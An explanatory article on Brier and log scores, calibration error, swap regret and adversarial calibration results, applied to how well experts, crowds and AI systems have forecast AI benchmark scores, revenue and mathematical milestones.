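# Calibration and no-regret guarantees for sequential forecasts of AI capabilities

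## What do calibration and regret measure?

Many forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence are probabilities. A forecaster might state a 60% chance that the best score on some benchmark (a fixed set of test problems that developers use to compare their models) will pass a given mark by a given date. A single result reveals little about the forecaster's reliability, because an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times in ten. A long run of results can show whether the stated probabilities are reliable, and the two main ways to assess it are calibration and regret. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occurred. Regret is measured by comparing the forecaster's total score with the score that a rival would have earned on the same questions.

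Over the past few decades, mathematicians have devised forecasting methods that provably achieve good calibration or low regret on every possible sequence of outcomes, even when past outcomes don't help predict future ones. These guarantees are attractive for forecasting AI capabilities, where the pace of change keeps shifting. Their value depends partly on what calibration and regret measure.

### Rounds and scores

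Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) is a typical question of this kind. The site, where members of the public post forecasts, opened it in February 2026, when the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 academic questions, was 38.3%. The answer will be the top score on the dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, on 18 December. Metaculus, another forecasting site, asked about several tests at once in *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*. The question drew 143 forecasters, though the site annulled the part about FrontierMath, a mathematics test. The answers to these questions are numbers. The theory is simplest for questions with a yes or no answer, but one can split any numerical question into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the best score will pass 60% by December.

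A round is one forecast and its outcome. In round $t$, the forecaster states a probability $p_t$, and the question then resolves under its stated rules to an outcome $y_t$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. After $T$ rounds, the record is a list of $T$ pairs $(p_t, y_t)$. The forecaster may be a person, a crowd or a computer program, and programs are now serious competitors. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put Metaculus' professional forecasters ahead of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance.

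The most widely used score for such a record comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the verification schemes of the day tempted meteorologists to study the scheme instead of the weather, and to forecast something other than what they expected. His remedy was to charge the forecaster the squared difference between probability and outcome, $(p_t - y_t)^2$. A forecast of 80% then costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and lower is better. (Brier added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure; the version for yes-or-no questions now in use counts only one of them.)

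The main alternative to the Brier score is the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. An 80% forecast has a log loss of 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. A 100% forecast that turns out wrong has a Brier score of 1 but an infinite log loss, which is why many theorems about bounded losses exclude the log loss.

What the two have in common is that a forecaster does best, by her own lights, to state what she believes. Suppose she believes the chance is $q$ and states $p$. Her expected Brier score is

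$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $p$, and the second is zero only at $p = q$, so she minimizes her expected loss by reporting what she believes. If she believes 60%, her expected loss is 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.33 for reporting 90%. For the log loss, the same conclusion follows from setting the derivative of $-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$ to zero. Other scores can seem sensible but reward misreporting. If the score were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, a forecaster who believes 60% would have an expected loss of 0.48 for reporting 60% and only 0.40 for reporting 100%.

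Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if a forecaster's single best choice is to state their true belief, whatever that belief is. They note that "skill scores", which rescale a forecaster's score against that of a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. They also warn against comparing scores across different sets of questions, because some things are harder to predict than others. For example, a low Brier score shows little skill if the questions were about benchmarks that were certain to be beaten.

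### Calibration error in ten questions

Suppose a forecaster answers ten questions about benchmark records. She gives a probability of 20% for five of them and 80% for the other five. Three of the first five events happen, and four of the second five do.

For each probability $p$ that she used, let $n(p)$ be the number of forecasts at $p$ and $m(p)$ the number of those whose events happened. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, define the calibration error in the way that has become standard for forecasts made in sequence:

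$$\sum_p \left|\, m(p) - p\, n(p) \,\right|.$$

Her five forecasts of 20% implied one event, but three happened, a gap of 2. Her 80% forecasts implied four events, and four happened. Her calibration error is therefore 2 events, meaning that two more records fell than her forecasts implied. The error adds up the absolute values of the gaps, so a surplus at one probability cannot offset a shortfall at another. Among forecasts with the same probability, only the total number of events matters, not which ones happened or in what order.

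A colleague who knows only that about seven in ten such questions resolve "yes" could answer 70% every time. Seven of the ten events happened, so the colleague's calibration error is $|7 - 0.7 \times 10| = 0$. This score is perfect even though the forecasts give no information about which benchmarks will be beaten. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) make the general point that calibration alone does not distinguish a predictor that always gives the average from the best possible predictor, because both are perfectly calibrated.

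*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a simple example in which it rains on odd days and stays dry on even days. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Over an even number of days both are exactly calibrated, but the first has an average Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25 (lower is better). A third forecaster, who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, is badly calibrated but scores 0.0625, a quarter of the second forecaster's score.

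### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score reflects the difference because it is the sum of squared calibration error and refinement. In the ten-question example, the forecaster's total Brier score is 2.8: the five forecasts at 20% contribute $3 \times 0.64 + 2 \times 0.04 = 2.0$, and the five at 80% contribute $4 \times 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.8$. If we keep her two groups of questions but replace each group's forecast with the frequency observed in it, the 20% becomes 60%, the 80% stays the same, and the total falls to 2.0, which is the refinement. The 0.8 reduction is the squared calibration error, which is $n(p)$ times the squared gap between $p$ and the observed frequency, summed over all the probabilities used.

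| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events expected | Events observed | Brier total | Refinement | Squared calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| All | 10 | 5 | 7 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The split is exact for any record and follows from the formula already given for the expected Brier score. Replacing the belief $q$ in that formula with a group's observed frequency $f$, then multiplying by the number of forecasts $n$ in the group, gives the group's refinement, $n f(1-f)$, plus its squared calibration error, $n(p-f)^2$. Meteorologists worked this out in the 1960s and 1970s. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that the same split holds for every proper score. Under the log loss, the ten questions have a total loss of 7.78, of which 5.87 is refinement and 1.91 is due to the wrong label.

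Refinement reflects knowledge of the subject. The colleague who said 70% throughout has a total Brier score of 2.1, all of it refinement. The forecaster's refinement is 2.0. Sorting the benchmarks into likely and unlikely ones improved her score by only 0.1, because the outcome occurred for 60% of the "unlikely" group and 80% of the "likely" group. The probabilities she assigned to the two groups then added 0.8 in calibration error, so her total of 2.8 was well behind that of the colleague, who hadn't distinguished between benchmarks at all. Brier noticed a milder case of this in 85 rain forecasts, where the stated probabilities were related to how often it rained but the forecaster needed to adjust the scale.

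Splitting the Brier score into calibration error and refinement can mislead when a forecaster has a short record. If the forecaster never states the same probability twice, each group contains one question, its observed frequency is 0 or 1, and refinement is zero. The entire Brier score then counts as calibration error, however skilled the forecaster. The two parts are informative only when the number of distinct probabilities is small relative to the number of questions, so a forecaster with thirty resolved questions about AI can use only a few distinct probabilities.

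The plain and squared calibration errors are 2 and 0.8 in this example, but if either error's average per round shrinks to zero, so does the other's. This follows because the average squared error always lies between the square of the average plain error and the average plain error itself, as Foster and Hart note. Here the average plain error is 0.2 and the average squared error is 0.08, which lies between 0.04 and 0.2.

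### Regret against a stated rival

The comparison with the 70% colleague was a regret calculation. A forecaster's regret is her total loss minus the total loss of the best member of some comparison set, chosen in hindsight. The best constant forecast is the base rate (Brier proved this too), here 70%, so her regret against the set of all constant forecasts is $2.8 - 2.1 = 0.7$. Nobody could have known beforehand that 70% was the best constant, and regret measures the extra loss from not knowing it.

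The regret figure is meaningless without a specified comparison set. Against "always say 50%", which would have had a loss of 2.5, her regret is 0.3. Against "always say 20%", it is minus 1.8, which makes her look like an expert. If the set includes every possible list of ten answers, its best member has a loss of zero, so her regret equals her whole Brier score. No method can guarantee that this will be small. In this field, "no regret" means that regret grows more slowly than $T$, so the average per round goes to zero. The strength of such a claim depends on the rivals in the set.

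One comparison set ties the two halves of the subject together. Let the rivals be all the relabellings of the forecaster's own forecasts: rules of the form "whenever she says 20%, say this instead; whenever she says 80%, say that". In symbols, each rule is a function $\phi$ from probabilities to probabilities, and her regret against the best of them is

$$\max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ (p_t - y_t)^2 - (\phi(p_t) - y_t)^2 \right].$$

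The best $\phi$ replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed when it was stated. The same replacement produced the refinement, so the regret is $2.8 - 2.0 = 0.8$, the squared calibration error. Fishelson, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration*, call this quantity swap regret, because the rival swaps one action for another wherever it occurs. They use its equality with squared calibration error to turn methods for repeated games into methods for calibrated forecasting. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibeating Made Simple*, define calibration error for any proper loss as total loss minus refinement, which equals swap regret.

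Some relabellings map every forecast to the same number, so regret against the best constant forecast is at most the squared calibration error (0.7 versus 0.8 in the example). A perfectly calibrated forecaster therefore never loses to a constant forecast. But, like the 50% rain forecaster, she can lose heavily to a rival who sorts the questions better. Protecting against such rivals requires methods that combine several forecasters.

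The identity also explains why people who act on forecasts should care about calibration. Suppose a security team prepares for a new AI capability whenever its forecast is above 50%, and that preparing in vain and being caught unprepared each count as a loss of one. Following the ten forecasts, the team is caught unprepared three times at 20% and prepares in vain once at 80%, for a total loss of four. Had it read "20%" as 60%, it would have prepared every time and lost three. Foster and Hart prove in their later paper that, in general, the calibration error measured in the decision maker's own losses equals the regret from taking the forecasts at face value. If that error is near zero for all bounded stakes, no one with such stakes who acts on the forecasts could have gained much by reinterpreting them.

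### Outcomes without a model

Calibration error and regret are calculated from a finished record of forecasts and outcomes. To guarantee in advance that either will be small, a forecaster has to specify which sequences of outcomes the guarantee covers. Statisticians usually assume a model, for instance that all questions of one type have the same fixed chance of resolving "yes". That assumption fits questions about AI badly because their outcomes are non-stationary, meaning that their chances change over time. The chance that a benchmark record will rise ten points in six months might be 30% one year, 80% the next, and close to zero once the best models approach the ceiling. A forecaster can try to model the change, but then the guarantee is only as reliable as that model of AI progress.

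The theory of sequential forecasting replaces the model with an adversary. In Dai and Fishelson's setup, the forecaster picks a probability in each round while the adversary picks the outcome, and then both see what the other chose. The adversary knows every past forecast and outcome, and may know the forecaster's method, but does not see the current forecast before choosing. A bound on calibration error or regret that holds against this adversary holds for every sequence of outcomes, including whichever one AI progress produces, so using it does not require assuming that AI developers are trying to make forecasts fail. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) distinguishes this adaptive adversary from an oblivious one, who cannot react to the forecasts. Benchmark results mostly resemble the choices of an oblivious adversary, since few engineers consult a forecasting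 site before training a model. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that it is possible for a forecaster to stay calibrated even against an adaptive adversary.

Some guarantees about forecasts require no assumption about the future. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives a very simple case, where the only requirement is that the forecasts add up to nearly the number of events. The forecaster says 0% in the first round and afterwards repeats the previous outcome, saying 100% if the event happened in the previous round and 0% if it did not. The forecasts then add up to the number of events in all rounds but the last, so their sum never differs from the total number of events by more than 1, whatever happens. This follows from arithmetic alone, and Perdomo and Recht say openly that the proof does not rely on the past resembling the future.

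The same example shows how weak such a promise can be. Suppose ten outcomes alternate, starting with an event. The copying forecaster says 0% before every event and 100% before every non-event. The forecasts add up to five and there are five events, so the promise holds exactly, yet the total Brier score is 10, the worst possible. Calibration error, which is also 10 here, and regret are far more demanding tests, but guarantees about them also bound only a total over many rounds. They don't determine which rounds the errors fall in or how accurate the next forecast will be.

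A regret bound is informative only over many questions. Suppose a method is proven to have total regret, in Brier score, of at most $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ questions. After 10,000 questions, its average regret is at most 0.01 per question, which is a strong guarantee. After ten questions, the bound is 0.32 per question. The forecaster who thought five benchmarks were unlikely to be beaten, and saw three of them beaten, had an average regret of 0.07 against the best constant forecast, well below 0.32.

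## How well have experts and AI systems forecast so far?

Published records of forecasts about AI are short, with far closer to ten questions than ten thousand. They come from tournaments, surveys and a standing panel that collected forecasts before anyone knew the answers. AI systems now compete with all of the human forecasters, who include AI specialists, other domain experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record on other subjects).

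### Benchmark scores

One of the earliest forecasting records began in August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned the platform Hypermind to forecast the best scores on several AI benchmarks. The two best known were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level. For MATH, the forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% by the end of June 2022. The actual best score was 50.3%.

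Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed the MMLU result by a wide margin. Reasonable forecasts of AI benchmarks were therefore possible in 2022, though this evidence comes from only two questions.

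The Forecasting Research Institute collected a larger record of forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, all superforecasters or domain experts, answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the domain experts had assigned to four AI results.

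| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These percentages are not comparable with a 9% forecast on an ordinary yes-or-no question, because in each case the result itself sets the threshold. On MATH and MMLU, participants gave a distribution over possible scores in 2024, so the figures are presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the one achieved, since the probability of one exact score would be tiny. For the Olympiad, they forecast the year of the first gold medal, and 2.3% is presumably the probability of gold by 2025. If a forecaster's distributions are calibrated, the probability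 she gives to at least as much progress as occurred averages about 50% in the long run. Both groups gave probabilities well below that.

The superforecasters did poorly partly because they missed recent news. Steinhardt notes that in the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, although Google's Minerva model had raised the record from 7% to 50% in July 2022. They later revised their forecasts upward. The best score had passed 55% by June 2023.

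The domain experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the whole tournament. Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. For MATH, though, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

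The people who made the low AI forecasts were too optimistic about green technology, so general caution about technology cannot explain those forecasts. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram and domain experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. At least one AI forecast from 2022 was also too high. On Metaculus, *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022) asked about the harder QuALITY questions, with a deadline of January 2025. The community forecast was 80.6, and the result was 69.7.

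People who expected rapid progress did better at forecasting the 2025 benchmark results. AI Digest, an AI publication, collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, reached mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped compare the group's median forecasts with the results.

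| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

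The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents had reasoned that AI companies train models specifically for that test, and that scores climb quickly once they reach the middle of the curve. Epoch AI still finds those arguments sound and is puzzled that the score stopped near 81%. On Cybench, many respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, which would draw attention to their models' ability to attack computer systems. The RE-Bench result is uncertain because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks.

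A more select group did worse on FrontierMath. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs, collects new forecasts every month from AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes forecasts from 339 domain experts. The great majority of these forecasts were far more conservative than the warnings of AI company leaders. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. According to his *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, a level he had not expected until about 2030. AI Digest's self-selected readers had thus forecast more progress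 for the end of 2025 than most of the panel later forecast for the end of 2026.

AI systems surpassed the panel's programming forecasts even sooner. In the survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median domain expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The test is coarse, however. A reader commented under the institute's post that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so each additional solution adds nearly seven percentage points.

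A third set of forecasts concerned time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates these horizons. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among domain experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still open. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to those of the other two groups.

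Todd suggests two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the recent faster trend would last, and he often forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misjudged the shape of benchmark curves. He now thinks a logarithmic scale is appropriate. On that scale, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so small early gains on a hard benchmark deserve more weight than forecasters tend to give them.

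### A famous open problem

The largest error in these records concerns mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved the problem, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

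Forecasts made closer to the event were higher, but still low. The median domain expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

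Someone could have held both the 60% and 5% forecasts without contradiction, since a constant 5% chance each year from 2026 to 2040 adds up to a 54% chance over the whole period ($1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$). If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, the 60% forecast will score fairly well, with a Brier score of 0.16, and the 5% forecast will score very badly, with a Brier score of 0.90 and a log loss of 3.0. A 50% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69. A single miss like this would be only weak evidence of poor forecasting.

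### Revenue, risks and public opinion

The AI Digest respondents did less well on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. It removed a fourth area, persuasion, from its framework, which voided that question. The average Brier score of the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time.

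Forecasts of revenue missed by more. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling even the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. The expert panel's superforecasters later underestimated revenue for 2026 too. Todd reports that they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and that the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

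Some forecasts of AI's wider effects were too high. AI Digest's respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the share was about 0.6%. Progress has also been slower than in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. Todd cites an estimate that it has moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, although the scenario underestimated revenue. He adds that AI company leaders were generally a little too optimistic, and that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

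Todd's article is a useful scorecard of past forecasts, but he chose which ones to discuss. By his own count, three of his formal forecasts fell inside his stated ranges, and the two that missed were far too low.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts too, and their records are much longer because they can answer hundreds of questions at a time. ForecastBench, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives them 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from series such as stock prices or counts of riots. The rest are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

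Superforecasters were still ahead of AI in October 2025. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5. A linear projection put parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In early 2026, the panel's forecasters gave later dates for when AI would beat this superforecaster baseline. The median answers were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among domain experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026).

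The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values around 0.15. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

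Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, disputes that this is parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers. The institute concedes that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. Even GPT-4.5 had answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the ranking depends on a chain of intermediate models whose questions overlapped. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

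On market questions, systems on the main leaderboard are given the current market forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied it, with a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the market's. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) recomputed the scores in August and found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench reliably beat the market forecast they were given, after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their parity on these questions may therefore mean only that neither improves much on the market.

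The Metaculus review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) covers four quarterly contests between a team of the site's professional forecasters and a team of the best bots, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals won all four, and chance could plausibly explain their margin only in the last quarter of 2024. By summer 2026, their lead over the ten best bots was no longer statistically clear, as Wilson's results showed.

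On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to everyone, for the first time. The Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang had spent less than 150 hours developing the winning bot, which beat the entries of four startups. A year earlier, one of Metaculus' own bots had come 37th out of 551. However, the tournament lasts only about four months, and its human entrants are not necessarily the best available. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) likens such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. It still concludes that AI forecasters are now close to the best humans, which de Neufville had denied a year before. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

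Very little of this success concerns AI progress. Typical ForecastBench questions are about inflation expectations, swimming records or bird flu, and the Cup included a question on the price of Brent crude. On questions about AI itself, Astral Codex Ten reports that the best AI forecasters, like the best humans, have underestimated progress every year. Both groups gave the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that instructing an AI forecaster to assume fast progress does not help, because it raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what that assumption implies.

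### Errors in the same direction

Forecasts about AI capabilities have a short track record. The clearest evidence from the 2022 tournament is four results, and the AI Digest survey had ten resolved questions. The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, so that forecasters build a track record sooner.

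Most of the errors were also underestimates of progress, including those on MATH, MMLU, Cybench, OSWorld, LiveCodeBench Pro, open mathematics problems and company revenue. The main exceptions among benchmark forecasts are SWE-bench Verified and Metaculus' question about QuALITY. Someone who follows the field closely published ten predictions about what AI would still be unable to do at the end of 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of August, by which time a prediction held with 80% confidence had already failed because AI models had finished two Pokémon games without special training.

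These errors are correlated, because a single new model can raise many scores at once. While AI Digest's survey was open, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% and on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same capability. Forecasters who underestimate that capability will forecast too low on nearly every benchmark, so ten such misses are weaker evidence against them than ten independent misses.

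Astral Codex Ten describes a disagreement among forecasting researchers about how to interpret this. Some see 2022 to 2026 as one large correlated miss, which even good forecasters sometimes have. They expect errors to even out later, so they would leave current forecasts alone. Others would raise current forecasts because they suspect that the usual method of starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly works badly for AI, and that reasoning from broad trends such as scaling laws (the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power and data) has done better.

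## Can a forecaster stay calibrated whatever the outcomes?

A forecaster who has underestimated AI progress for four years can still be certain, without contradicting herself, that her forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that an ideal Bayesian forecaster is always certain of this. Her certainty gives nobody else a reason to trust her. No fixed rule for turning past results into probabilities stays calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. A forecaster can guarantee calibration if she picks her forecasts partly at random, but the guarantee is weak until she has answered a great many questions.

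### Certainty by one's own lights

Dawid's forecaster starts with probabilities for everything she might observe and updates them by the rules of conditional probability as results come in. Her probabilities are coherent, which means that no combination of bets she considers fair would guarantee her a loss. Dawid also assumes feedback, meaning that the forecaster knows all earlier outcomes before she makes each forecast. This excludes someone who forecasts the whole of next year's weather on 31 December or answers all of a tournament's questions in one sitting.

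Dawid checks a forecaster's calibration by comparing her average forecast with the frequency of events on a test set of rounds. The test set might contain every round with a forecast near 30%, or every round that follows an event. The only restriction is that each round must be included or excluded before its outcome, since otherwise a critic could pick only the rounds in which nothing happened. Dawid proves that, for any test set that keeps growing, the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency shrinks to zero with probability 1 according to the forecaster's own probabilities.

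The reason is that her forecast $p_t$ is her own expectation of the outcome $y_t$, given everything she knows. In her view, the differences $y_t - p_t$ are like the winnings from a series of fair bets. Their total over $n$ rounds typically grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$, so their average goes to zero. No way of selecting the bets in advance makes them profitable.

Suppose a forecaster states a median for each new benchmark score, a value she thinks the score is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and 80 of her first 100 medians turn out to be too low. By her own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more misses in that direction was less than one in a billion. Yet if she is coherent, she must still give a probability of exactly 50% to the next score exceeding her next median. She may well have raised her medians as the results came in, but her latest one already reflects anything she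 learned from the misses. If she adds a further correction for past underestimates, she is, strictly speaking, incoherent.

Dawid regarded this as a problem for the theory of coherence. He argued that no realistic forecaster is so sure of herself, and that a sensible one would change or replace her probabilities when they clearly disagree with reality, as she would with a statistical system. Joseph Kadane, a statistician who commented on the paper, was less troubled, because coherence only requires beliefs to be consistent with each other. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent, but Kadane would expect them to be wrong within days.

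An outsider therefore needs some other reason to expect calibration, and Dawid gives one. If the outcomes follow one of the models the forecaster considers possible, and enough data would reveal which one, her forecasts will almost certainly become calibrated. For AI progress, this means assuming that the right trend is already among her candidates. Dawid also asked whether some coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence, which he thought doubtful but not impossible.

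### Why every fixed rule can fail

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that no forecaster can stay calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. In its counterexample, the chance of rain is calculated from the forecast and never equals it. If the forecast is 70%, for instance, the chance of rain is 30%. The frequency of rain on days with a 70% forecast then tends to 30%, so the forecaster is not calibrated.

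A simpler construction, which goes back to Dawid's reply to Oakes, does not even need chance. In 2013, Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, described it as a rule for an adversary:

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_t < 1/2,\\ 0 & \text{if } p_t \ge 1/2.\end{cases}$$

Every forecast is then at least one half away from its outcome. All rounds with the same forecast have the same outcome, so their errors cannot cancel, and the calibration error is at least $T/2$. If the forecaster always says 50%, the event never happens and the error is $T/2$. If the forecaster always says 40%, the event happens every time and the error is $0.6T$.

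Learning from past outcomes does not help. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and then states the frequency of events so far. Against this adversary, the outcomes alternate, starting with a non-event. Over ten rounds, she says 50% five times, and the event never occurs in those rounds. It occurs in each of the other five, when she says 0%, 33%, 40%, 43% and 44%. Her calibration error totals 5.9 events, although anyone who noticed the alternation could have predicted every outcome. If she switches to a rule that detects alternation, the adversary will defeat it with a different sequence.

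For every deterministic rule, there is a sequence of outcomes, fixed in advance, on which the rule's average calibration error is at least 0.5 per round. The rule's forecasts depend only on the outcomes so far, so anyone who knows the rule can work out the whole sequence before the first round, and no adversary needs to react to the forecasts. This applies to Bayesian updating, to extending a trend, and to any AI system that always gives the same answer to the same input.

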